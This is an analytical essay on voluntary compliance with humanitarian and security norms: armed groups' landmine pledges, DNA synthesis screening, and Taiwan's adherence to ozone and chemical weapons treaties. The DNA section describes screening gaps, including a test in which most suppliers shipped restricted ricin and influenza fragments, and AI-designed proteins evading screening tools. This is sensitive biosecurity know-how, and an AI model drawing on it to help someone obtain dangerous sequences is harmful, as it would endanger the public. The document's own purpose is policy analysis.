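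The first method shows no effect of signing the deed, and the second shows a large one. For a group that would otherwise have a 50% chance of using mines in a given year, the corrected estimate implies that signing lowers the chance to about 16%, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 3% to 46%.

The correction makes this much difference because, in the second model, the groups that signed were otherwise more inclined to use mines than those that did not. That is the opposite of what happened with the SPLM/A, and it fits poorly with Geneva Call's 2007 list, on which 18 of 34 signatories had no reported history of mine use. The estimate of this inclination comes from a statistical pattern and relies on assumptions about unrecorded causes that nobody can check directly. The estimated size of the effect depends on the same assumptions.

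The paper concludes that the treaty has no notable effect of its own on governments, because the states that joined were mostly those that already did without mines. But correcting for this selection barely changes the estimate while almost doubling the standard error, so the result is no longer statistically significant. This supports only a weaker conclusion, that the treaty may restrain governments about as much as the uncorrected estimate suggests, or not at all. After allowing for selection, the 2011 version found that members were more likely to go on using mines, so the result also depends on how the model is set up.

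The deed result is more consistent, appearing in the 2011 version, the preprint and the published article, as summarised in Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms*. It also mostly held in tests that left out Somalia or included only the groups that Geneva Call had contacted. But the data include only 13 signings by armed groups. The measure of mine use is also too broad, because it counts bombs that a fighter detonates on command, which the deed allows. A signatory that switched from tripwires to command detonation would have kept its promise but still counted as a mine user. On balance, the study is moderate evidence that the deed restrains some groups, but weak evidence about how much.

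### Recognition, and the strength to do without mines

In the preprint's data, groups with more troops were more likely to sign, and groups that controlled territory were less likely to. The preprint's explanation is that mines are most useful for defending land and that large groups depend on them less, so groups tend to sign when they would lose little by giving up mines.

Konaev and Fazal add a political motive, the desire for recognition. They found that strong secessionist groups, which want their own state and have a sizeable army, were almost 60 percent more likely to sign than weak secessionist groups, and also more likely to sign than groups with other aims. If one in ten weak secessionist groups signed, for example, about one in six strong ones would. A weak group may want recognition just as much, but it depends more on mines, so it has more to lose by giving them up.

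*Rebellion, War Aims & the Laws of War* (Fazal 2017) explains why secessionists care so much about how other countries see them. Most countries today recognise states rather than governments. Rebels who overthrow a government take over a state that others already recognise, even if those others dislike the new rulers. Secessionists who win on the battlefield still have to gain recognition by persuading foreign governments, above all the great powers, that the new state can govern its territory and will follow the rules. Promising to give up mines is one way to make that case. Fazal treats such compliance as strategic, so it could end if the group stopped expecting anything in return.

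The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) had less to gain from signing. It wanted power in Colombia rather than a new state, and Colombia had joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2000, so FARC's signature could not have pushed the government to join. Geneva Call tried from 2006 to persuade FARC to sign, and President Juan Manuel Santos publicly appealed to it in August 2010 to stop using mines. FARC never signed, but in 2015 it began removing mines as part of peace talks with the government. Those talks offered FARC more than Geneva Call could, and they show that a group can give up mines for reasons unrelated to a deed.

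### Objections to dealing with armed groups

Governments' fear of making rebels look legitimate has shaped the laws of war for decades. When states negotiated additions to the Geneva Conventions in the 1970s, Fazal writes, they argued about whether armed groups could take part, and eventually let some speak but not vote. Peace Science Digest raises the related concern that a group can earn credit for giving up mines while still killing people in other ways. But it favours the deeds because they give outsiders a way to influence armed groups without force.

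Konaev and Fazal say that secessionists who sign in the hope of recognition will almost certainly be disappointed. This should reassure governments, but it is bad news for Geneva Call, because the hope of recognition is a large part of why strong secessionists sign. If groups learn that recognition never comes, Geneva Call will have to rely on smaller rewards to get them to sign the deed. Konaev and Fazal mention help with mine clearance, more support among the local population and a stronger position in talks about autonomy or power-sharing. These benefits matter, especially in a place as heavily mined as Iraqi Kurdistan, but a group can get some of them without giving up a weapon it needs.

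Governments can also keep inspectors out. Humanitarian law obliges them to let relief organisations such as the Red Cross reach civilians, but Geneva Call does not deliver relief, so each government can decide whether to admit it. Turkey has consistently refused. Konaev and Fazal argue that refusing can backfire, because a group gets political credit for offering to comply while nobody can check whether it has, and the government's own citizens go without mine clearance. They may be right about the long-term harm, but a government that mainly wants to isolate its opponents may still accept it.

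The deed has little to offer groups that do not want a place in the international system. Fazal's examples include religious movements that reject that system, such as the Islamic State and Boko Haram, and groups that fight mainly for profit, possibly including the Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone. Konaev and Fazal accept that persuasion works best on groups with clear political ambitions. This considerably limits the deed's reach, since jihadist groups do much of the fighting in several countries where armed groups now lay mines, including Mali, Burkina Faso and Nigeria.

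Armed groups also split. Konaev and Fazal cited a Red Cross finding in 2018 that more groups had emerged in the previous seven years than in the 70 before, partly because older ones had broken up. A breakaway faction may not consider itself bound by its former leaders' signature, so Geneva Call has to start talks again, perhaps with commanders who cannot control their fighters. The approach can still work, but staff have to keep talking to each new group for years. The statistical evidence here is thin because Gleditsch and colleagues' data leave out some signatories, most of them small organisations and splinter groups.

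### A pledge modelled on a treaty that states are leaving

The withdrawals of the three Baltic states took effect in December 2025, and those of Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that they were the first in the Mine Ban Treaty's history. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined, so the treaty now has 162 members, the same number as at the end of 2014. The five states left even though at least 22 member states, the UN Secretary-General and more than 100 Nobel laureates had expressed concern (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2025). In the terms of the game, the five governments decided that mines were worth more to them than their reputation on this issue.

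The withdrawals don't release an armed group from its own pledge, which bans mines in all circumstances, but they could make new signatures harder to get. The departing governments cited the security situation in their region, and armed groups that refuse to sign argue similarly that they need mines against a stronger army. A secessionist movement that wants to look like a responsible state can now also point to respected European democracies that have kept the option of using mines.

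So far there is little evidence that armed groups respond to the treaty's membership. In Gleditsch and colleagues' data, governments used fewer mines as more countries joined, but the number of members had no measurable effect on whether armed groups signed the deed. But membership was growing throughout those years and no state had left, so the data cannot show what happens when respected members leave.

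ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the latest Landmine Monitor, published on 24 November 2026, found new mine use by armed groups in 12 countries. Adding Myanmar, where militias also use mines widely, gives the same 13 countries as in the previous edition. Armed groups were therefore laying mines in all of them before the European withdrawals took effect.

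Myanmar recorded 1,891 casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, more than any other country for the third year in a row. Almost two-thirds of its townships have some contamination. The army has never accepted the treaty and uses mines heavily, so an armed group that gives them up still faces an enemy that uses them. Six groups there had signed the deed by 2009. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) describes reports that all parties to the civil war are using anti-personnel mines, but this is too general to show whether any of the six has broken its promise. Newer forces are laying some of the mines. BNI's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies* names the People's Defence Forces, which formed after the 2021 military coup, as well as ethnic armed organisations.

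Finding out which groups have kept their word would require inspections where they fight. Landmine Monitor relies mainly on public information and does not send researchers into war zones.

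## DNA synthesis companies that screen orders without being required to

A DNA company is easier to check on than an armed group, because anyone can place an order and see whether it arrives. These companies build DNA from chemicals, without needing the organism it comes from. A customer enters a sequence of the genetic code's four letters on a website, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. Orders range from short pieces to whole genes. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, list pharmaceutical companies, universities and contract research firms as the main buyers. They use the DNA to develop vaccines and drugs, among many other things.

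A tiny fraction of orders could help someone make a weapon. In 2002, scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from published sequence data and purchased DNA, without starting from a live virus. The result did not surprise specialists, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), but it changed the policy debate because securing virus samples was no longer enough to prevent someone from obtaining a virus. In 2018, a Canadian team reported synthesizing horsepox, a relative of smallpox that many had thought too large to make this way. Turning DNA into a working virus still takes skill, which some experts consider a bigger barrier than access to DNA.

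Nearly all states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, promising not to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. Article IV obliges each state to prohibit and prevent such activity on its territory but lets it choose how. The convention dates from 1972, before anyone sold genes by mail order, and it allows work with dangerous organisms for peaceful purposes, so buying a virus gene for vaccine research is lawful. It also has no inspectors. A government can therefore be a member in good standing without requiring its DNA companies to screen orders, and most governments have not required it.

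### How the companies agreed on a protocol

Blue Heron, an American company founded in 1999, was one of the first to screen orders. After the 2001 anthrax letters, it tried out software that compared orders with the sequences of dangerous pathogens. Many competitors did not check. In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a small, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. That summer, Blue Heron and six other companies formed an association to agree on security practices and gain a say in regulation. A 2004 US law had made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus punishable by 25 years to life in prison, and it defined the virus so broadly that companies feared they might break the law by filling an ordinary order. The association relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

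In 2009, the industry nearly adopted a weaker screening standard. A group founded by five German companies had drafted a code under which human experts would review suspicious matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, instead proposed a fully automated check against a prepared list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many companies already screened more thoroughly, and the two companies withdrew the plan within a few months. In November they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose Harmonized Screening Protocol kept the human review. No law prohibited the cheaper standard, so the episode is some evidence that large DNA companies care about their reputation for safety.

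A member following the protocol first checks the sequence. The founders' launch statement, ATUM's (formerly DNA2.0) *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, commits members to use software to compare the complete sequence of every order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and at least one international reference collection. If the software finds a match with a pathogen or toxin, an expert decides whether to accept the order, accept it after more checks on the customer, or reject it. Elegen, which follows the protocol, describes the same combination of automated analysis and manual review in *Biosecurity Screening*.

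The company also checks the customer, collecting their contact details and institution and looking them up on government lists. Anyone who orders a sequence from a regulated pathogen must explain what it is for, and the company verifies the customer independently. Since 2017, members have promised to supply such sequences only to genuine laboratories in government, universities, non-profit institutes and industry. Version 3.0 of the protocol, from September 2024, bars members from selling DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers that will not identify the final user.

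If doubts remain, the member refuses the order and may report it, which in the United States means contacting the FBI. Companies find reporting awkward because customers trust them with confidential research and most odd-looking orders are innocent. Members keep their screening records for at least eight years. The US government's 2010 guidance recommended the same period because prosecutors have eight years to bring a charge of illegally possessing a biological agent.

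The protocol leaves much to each company's judgement. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, by a working group of the consortium, describes how hard it is to measure screening accuracy when the definitions of risk are ambiguous. A 2024 survey of 18 companies, summarised by Epstein and colleagues, found that screening sensitivity varied between companies. The working group became a permanent body that year, but by June 2026 it had not issued a common test or standard.

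### Who has joined, and why others stay out

Writers on biosecurity often credit the consortium's members with about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. The figure dates from the consortium's launch in 2009, when the trade magazine GEN reported that the five founders made 80% of all synthesised genes. It is weak evidence for the market of 2026, because it counted genes rather than all synthetic DNA and the market has changed greatly since, especially in China. One estimate now puts Chinese suppliers' share of the world market at 40%. If that is right, the consortium can reach 80% only if its members include at least half of Chinese production, even if every supplier elsewhere belongs.

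Mehta and Hopkins name BGI and Tsingke, two major Chinese suppliers, as participants in a voluntary scheme whose members attest to screening their orders. GenScript, one of the scheme's founders, has large operations in China. China has no national screening rule, so these companies have accepted a limit that their government does not impose. They have a commercial reason to screen, because American buyers account for roughly 30–40% of purchases worldwide. But the attestations are the companies' own claims, and the best-known independent test of DNA suppliers did not include Chinese ones.

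Screening costs a company more in expert staff, who examine matches and question customers, than in software. SecureDNA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Common Mechanism, from the non-profit IBBIS, are both free. The staff cost becomes harder to bear as the price of DNA falls. A review that takes $50 of staff time, for example, adds 5% to the cost of a $1,000 order but 50% to that of a $100 order. Questioning customers also delays delivery, and an impatient customer can go to a competitor.

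A company that supplies a controlled sequence to an unauthorised buyer may be legally liable, and screening reduces that risk. Some large customers also ask for screening. A 2022 California law requires the California State University system to adopt guidance on buying from suppliers with safeguards, and to consider the consortium's criteria. A disaster traced to mail-order DNA would also hurt the reputation of every company in the trade. But that reputational risk gives a small company only a weak reason to screen, because it would pay the full cost while its larger competitors got most of the benefit.

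These incentives strongly favor membership by companies already inclined to screen. Several of the founders were screening before 2009, so they gave up little by joining. The consortium's shared database and common rules probably made their screening more consistent, but its membership list does not show how many companies started screening because of it.

### What happened when researchers placed test orders

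*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) reports the best-known test, in which MIT researchers ordered DNA from 38 suppliers, all in countries that US officials had approved. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*, law enforcement knew about the test, which covered the practices in use in October 2023. The researchers sought genetic material from ricin, a poison, and from the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people from 1918, both under strict American control. They designed the orders so that any company following the US guidance of the time would detect them, then counted how many suppliers asked for proof of a legitimate need and how many shipped.

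Thirty-six of the 38 companies shipped the order. Only one of the 36 asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. It asked because of the ricin, and sent the influenza material without comment. The customer's details should also have raised questions, because the name was a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and the address belonged to an organisation without a laboratory. The team confirmed with harmless equivalents that a skilled person could have used the material.

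Consortium membership made no visible difference. The 36 suppliers that shipped were 24 of the 25 non-members tested and 12 companies that Epstein and colleagues count as members. The two groups received different orders, so their rates are not strictly comparable. But far fewer than 12 members would have shipped if the protocol had reliably stopped such sales.

The researchers later ran a second test on eight American suppliers outside the consortium, several weeks after law enforcement was due to have spoken to those suppliers about the first result. This time the researchers did not disguise the orders. All eight companies shipped, and none checked the customer's identity, asked for authorisation or reported the order. The sample was small, but the second result is more worrying than the first because these suppliers had probably just heard about the problem.

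None of the companies broke the law. American rules controlled the virus's complete genome but not the items that each supplier sent. Several consortium members told the researchers they had recognised the sequences and shipped them because they were legal and harmless on their own. They also said they could not demand authorisation without losing customers to less careful competitors. Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate that companies do not want to sell harmful DNA, but that nobody can tell them which researchers and projects are legitimate.

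The consortium publicly called the test misleading. According to Epstein and colleagues, it replied that the suppliers knew the orders were connected to prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' account of who the customer appeared to be. Even if the members knew of the MIT connection, only one company contacted the biosafety officer at the customer's institution, as the US guidance advised when a supplier found a dangerous sequence. The reply also covers only the consortium's members, so it does not explain the eight failures in the second test.

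Esvelt has an interest in the outcome because he founded the foundation behind SecureDNA, which the paper recommends. That is a reason for caution about the remedies, but the shipments are documented. The test could not establish whether most suppliers missed the sequences or saw them and shipped anyway. Better software would solve only the first problem.

Companies have been willing to fix their screening software. After the MIT test, operators of some commercial screening systems said they would update their software. In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft and two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, showed that proteins designed with AI could get past some screening tools. The team helped develop a patch, and in a second attempt the updated tools flagged all but 3% of the malicious orders.

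The commercial pressure not to ask questions is harder to remove, and the best evidence on this comes from France. In 2024, France alerted suppliers that its law, which carries criminal penalties, covered some of the partial sequences that other countries leave unregulated. Edison and colleagues report, without giving figures, that markedly more suppliers with French customers then adopted screening tools. The same companies had previously turned down free tools, so the most likely explanation is that they now had a legal reason to use them and could expect their competitors to do the same.

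### Making buyers insist on screened suppliers

A government can put pressure on a supplier it has no authority over by restricting where its own researchers may buy. This approach suits gene synthesis because a fairly small number of companies make most of the DNA, they can all check orders against the same list, and public funders pay for much of the research. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal money. A supplier that refuses to screen could lose all of these customers, wherever it is based. This resembles a treaty's ban on trade with non-members, but it applies to individual companies rather than whole countries.

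The United States first tried this in 2024, under President Biden. From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that declared they met a government screening framework. One supplier, Eurofins Genomics, explained the rule to customers in its *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* and encouraged them to prepare. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered the framework revised or replaced within 90 days, but this took 18 months. In the meantime, specialists disagreed about whether the framework still applied. Epstein and colleagues consider it rescinded, while the legal review treats it as in force until its replacement.

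On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Its requirements take effect in stages, with all of them in force from October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that campaigns for stronger screening. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from "Adherent Suppliers", which must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. These suppliers must also screen every order above a short minimum length with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

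The policy addresses several weaknesses of the consortium's protocol. NIST will maintain a common definition of dangerous sequences and send test orders to suppliers instead of relying on their assurances. Penalties apply to the buyer, so a researcher who uses an unapproved supplier can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to police their own purchasing, so the government does not have to watch every supplier.

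Three experts welcomed the policy with reservations in comments to *Science*, which 王 (2026) relays in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford University sees real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but calls some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it covers new benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, but not the many already in use. IFP judges in *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* that these machines can make only short pieces and cannot yet replace commercial suppliers, so the gap is minor for now.

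The main gap is privately funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and a supplier that serves only such customers loses nothing by ignoring the policy. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are meant to close this gap. Senators from both parties introduced the first in January 2026, and it would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA in the United States. The second was introduced on 31 August and went to a House committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither has passed, and both will lapse unless enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

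Major American DNA companies support a law requiring the whole market to screen orders, which is unusual for an industry facing regulation. Their support follows from what members told the MIT team, since a company that already pays for screening gains when its competitors have to pay too. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can also use such rules to keep out small ones, for which compliance is more expensive. Outside the industry, researchers, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter in June, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

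Other governments are at different stages:

- **European Union:** The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would oblige every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. It is still going through the legislative process, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.
- **United Kingdom:** Guidance from October 2024 asks suppliers to check sequences and customers, and to have customers update their details every 18 months. It remains voluntary.
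- **New Zealand:** A gene technology bill would make screening compulsory, but it has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.
- **International standards:** The International Organization for Standardization published a standard in 2024, ISO 20688-2, which includes screening of orders and identification of customers. It binds nobody by itself, but a law or a purchasing contract can require it.

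Mehta and Hopkins argue that American purchasing rules could reach roughly half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. This is plausible for companies that screen all their orders the same way. But a supplier could instead keep a separate procedure for customers who require screening, and the November policy encourages universal screening without requiring it.

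### One supplier that does not screen

Buyers who make screening a condition of purchase can influence suppliers that want respectable customers, but a person planning an attack can choose any supplier. Even if companies with 80% of the market screen perfectly, a dangerous customer can still buy from the remaining 20%. Market share is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to obtain dangerous DNA. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, instead set 2030 targets for the share of companies: more than 80% should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds efforts to improve screening.

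Meeting such targets would still leave the problem of repeated attempts. Suppose every supplier independently refuses a dangerous order 90% of the time. A buyer who tries ten suppliers then has about a 65% chance that at least one will ship, because the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Refusals alone do not stop a persistent buyer, particularly since companies cannot see one another's orders. Reporting helps more, because every refused order can then lead to an investigation. This makes the direct reports to the FBI and other authorities under the new US policy at least as important as its rules on refusal. Neither refusals nor reports help if the buyer knows of a supplier that never checks.

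Honest buyers need a public list of approved suppliers, but that list also gives a dangerous buyer some idea of which other companies to try. Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to make it hard to tell which supplier would let an order through. This becomes harder as more suppliers join the list and fewer remain off it, so the policy is safest if the list quickly covers nearly every supplier.

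Screening has some value even when some companies don't do it, because it denies attackers the most convenient suppliers. An attacker who has to look for an obscure one spends more time and may attract attention. A company that starts screening also helps immediately, because it fills each order separately and can refuse the next one. AI companies' safety pledges can also be undermined by one company that won't take part, but a developer that later changes its mind can't recall model weights it has already published.

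The value of screening depends on how serious the threat is, and experts disagree about that. Epstein and colleagues report that some regard screening as largely for show, because research institutions already supervise their scientists, while others fear AI will give many more people the skill to engineer a pandemic. In Popular Science's *It's easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*, the biodefence researcher Gregory Koblentz takes a middle position. He does not expect an attack tomorrow but wants safeguards in place before the technology becomes more powerful. Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI and DNA assembly since the spring have already made some current screening inadequate, and say they would shift their efforts elsewhere if screening as a whole became less reliable. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness,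 which would also help against a natural pandemic.

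## Taiwan: following treaties it is not allowed to join

The American policy on synthetic DNA takes customers away from suppliers that do not screen. Some treaties put the same kind of pressure on whole economies by restricting members' trade with non-members, usually to make them join. Taiwan could not join because Beijing opposes any step that would treat it as a state, but Taiwan depended on trade with members. In 2001, it had the world's eleventh-largest chemical industry and traded heavily in chemicals with the United States, Japan and Germany, according to *赴美加考察CWC列管丙類化學物質貿易管理制度報告* (陳, 2001), a Taiwanese trade official's account of a mission to Washington and Ottawa.

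### The ozone treaty's rules for non-members

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, in aerosols and to clean circuit boards, and halons, which were used to put out fires. Article 4 is meant to keep production from moving to countries that haven't given these chemicals up. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons from "any State not party to this Protocol" starting in 1990, and exports to such states starting in 1993. They also had to stop importing certain products containing them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and to discourage exports of the technology for making or using them.

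Under paragraph 8, members may keep trading with a non-member if a meeting of the parties determines that the non-member fully complies with the treaty's limits and has submitted data to show this. Colombia submitted its data while it was still outside the treaty, as the Ozone Secretariat reported to the parties' fifth meeting.

South Korea is perhaps the most important example of a country that joined under this pressure, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Korean companies made 52% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the country used in 1990, up from 36% a year earlier, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and Article 4 required members to consider banning goods made with CFCs, even if none remained in the product. South Korea joined in 1992, probably because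 of this threat. A year later, a panel of experts concluded that detecting such use would cost far more than it was worth, and the members dropped the idea.

South Korea had other reasons to join, including extra time and financial help for developing countries. India and China would not join without such help. The treaty's fund started with $160 million for 1991–93, and donors added $80 million to cover those two countries.

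### Whether Taiwan counted as a state

Article 4's trade bans apply to a "State not party", and most governments did not recognise Taiwan as a state. The DTI's *Montreal Protocol* (1993), a letter from the British trade department, set out two possible readings. If Taiwan was not a state, members could continue trading with it in these chemicals. If it counted as a non-party, they had to stop.

Barrett (1993), a Foreign Office legal adviser, thought in *Montreal Protocol* that the first reading was legitimate but too literal to fit the treaty's environmental aims. The second reading risked an "unliftable ban", because Taiwan could have met every limit and still needed a decision by the parties to get its trade back. The rules allowed the parties to decide by a two-thirds majority, without China's agreement. But Hogwood (1993), in *Montreal Protocol*, doubted that they would do so, because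 Britain's environment department regarded China's participation as "the jewel in the crown" and nobody wanted to risk China's withdrawal.

British diplomats looked for a compromise at the parties' meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992. Taiwan then raised the matter in a public statement. According to the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the statement ended hopes of a deal that China would accept.

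Britain settled on the first reading, which the US State Department also favoured. It protected Hong Kong's CFC trade with Taiwan and British-owned factories there. Hogwood acknowledged that Britain could tell Taiwan to comply but would find this difficult to enforce. Fletcher, a trade official, thought governments could still impose equivalent bans on their own authority, using the exception in world trade rules for measures that protect life and health. By June 1993, a draft European regulation used the phrase "any State not party" in most of the relevant articles, as Britain had wanted.

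Taiwan followed the Montreal Protocol's timetable even though it could not join the treaty. Its regulation set consumption at zero for halons from 1 January 1994 and for CFCs from 1 January 1996, according to 新北市政府環境保護局's *蒙特婁議定書列管化學物質管理辦法* (2019). These dates match the deadlines for developed countries, while developing countries, including China, had until 2010.

The United States may also have rewarded Taiwan for following the protocol. Analysts at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, told the 2001 delegation that Washington had lifted a ban on CFC trade with Taiwan after publishing a notice that Taiwan was complying. This account is second-hand, and it is hard to reconcile with the British understanding that the State Department did not think the bans applied to Taiwan. If it is right, the United States, a large trading partner, rewarded Taiwan's compliance on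 its own when the treaty's members could not agree to do so together.

Outsiders have only limited ways to check Taiwan's compliance. Treaty members report their figures to the secretariat and answer to a compliance committee, but Taiwan is not a member. *參加第13次維也納公約（COP-13）暨蒙特婁議定書第36次締約方會議（MOP-36）暨參訪行程* (張, 謝 and colleagues, 2025) describes how Taiwanese officials attended the 2024 meetings in Bangkok through a research institute that the UN accredits as a non-governmental organisation. One reason it gives for showing other countries what Taiwan has done is to avoid trade sanctions. Taiwan can also belong to the World Trade Organization, which admits customs territories, and the WTO's *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)* (2020) records its import ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. Other governments can therefore read the rule, but they cannot tell from it whether importers obey.

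Taiwan is now doing the same with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products but warm the climate. Members must ban HFC trade with non-members from 2033. Hong Kong did so in December 2025, according to the WTO's *Hong Kong, China #5098 (v.8)* (2026). Taiwan had already issued its own HFC rules in February 2025, according to Taiwan Today's *MOENV announces new regulations on HFCs* (2025).

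### Chemicals that could become weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. Its Annex on Chemicals sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and its Verification Annex sets a different rule for trading each schedule's chemicals with non-members.

| List | Example | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and close precursors, with almost no civilian use | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned since April 1997 |
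| Schedule 2: chemicals with some civilian uses | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | Banned since April 2000 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in large amounts | Phosgene, a poison gas and an ingredient of plastics | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

An end-use certificate is an assurance from the government of the buyer's country. Under Part VIII of the Verification Annex, it must state that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and that the buyer will not transfer them again. It must also list their types, quantities and uses, and name the final users. The annex has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's paragraph 8, so a non-member cannot escape the Schedule 2 ban by complying.

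That ban threatened little of Taiwan's trade. 陳 put the country's use of imported Schedule 2 chemicals in 1998 at about NT$2 million a year, roughly US$60,000. The government worried more about Schedule 3, because members were due to review those rules after five years and might replace the certificates with a ban. Makers of semiconductors, medicines, pesticides and dyed textiles needed the chemicals. By the government's estimate, the convention directly or indirectly affected industries with an output of NT$200 billion, or about US$6 billion.

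Taiwan began issuing end-use certificates in the late 1990s, and in July 1999 it brought them under its rules on strategic high-tech goods. A manufacturer that wanted one had to show its factory registration and describe the reaction or production process in which it would use the chemical. Members of the convention accepted these certificates even though most did not recognise Taiwan's government.

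In 1998, US officials tried to soften the Schedule 2 ban by offering to help American companies transfer the production technology to Taiwan before the ban began. Taiwanese companies showed little interest because their home market was too small. Unlike other non-members, Taiwan and Israel were also exempt from American export controls on certain production technology, according to the US government presentation *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2004). If the 1998 plan had worked, the ban would have led to new production of Schedule 2 chemicals in Taiwan, where the convention's inspectors could not go.

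The 2001 delegation asked the United States and Canada to treat Taiwan as a member for trade purposes, as with CFCs, or to arrange inspections through separate agreements, as with nuclear material. The Americans replied that neither model was likely to apply because this was a security treaty, and advised Taiwan to reach an understanding with China first. The Canadians thought Taiwan already behaved like a member, and pointed out that the organisation running the convention is not a UN body, so its members could decide the matter themselves. The trade official came home doubtful but recommended that Taiwan set up its own inspection system and consider inviting the convention's inspectors.

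### China as the supplier

The Schedule 2 ban did not keep the chemicals out of Taiwan. *CWC-Restricted Chemicals in Taiwan* (2007), a leaked cable from the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, reported that Taiwan had imported about US$5 million of them from China between January 2004 and October 2006. That is around US$1.8 million a year, or 30 times the 1998 figure, though the 2004–2006 figure came from a survey and the 1998 figure from customs records, so they may not be fully comparable. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and called the shipments "internal transfers", which would put them outside the ban on exports to non-members.

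China also supplied about half of Taiwan's Schedule 3 imports. Other members required a certificate from Taiwan's trade bureau, but China accepted one from a private industry association, which was much easier to get. This gave Chinese suppliers an advantage over competitors that followed the stricter rule. It also meant that no government had vouched for the final user, and Chinese officials could not inspect factories in Taiwan to check for themselves.

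The cable reported no signs of a chemical weapons programme, but no outside inspectors were checking Taiwan's trade, production or stocks. American diplomats suggested that Australia, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States could carry out inspections and also replace China as suppliers. Taiwanese officials reacted positively, even to visits to military sites, but they would not accept Chinese inspectors and warned that the plan needed approval at the highest level.

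### Nuclear inspections under a separate agreement

Taiwan had this kind of arrangement for nuclear material. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before losing China's seat at the UN in 1971. Soon afterwards it also lost its membership of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The IAEA has continued to inspect Taiwan's sites under agreements including a 1971 agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

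American pressure helped make this work. The United States supplied Taiwan's nuclear power reactors and was its main protector against China. In 1988, it made Taiwan shut down a research reactor and end secret work towards a nuclear weapon. Of the three cases, this is the one in which Taiwan most clearly gave up something its government had wanted. But the pressure came from Taiwan's protector, so the case shows little about what a trade clause could do by itself.

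### Whether Taiwan would have complied anyway

Taiwan also wanted recognition, as many secessionist armed groups do. Its public statement in Copenhagen helped to wreck a compromise that might have secured its trade, which suggests that it sometimes cared more about its standing than about trade. If so, it might have phased out CFCs without any threat. The phase-out also proved cheaper than industry had feared. The OECD cites case studies in which many American industries replaced CFCs faster, at lower cost or with greater environmental benefits than expected.

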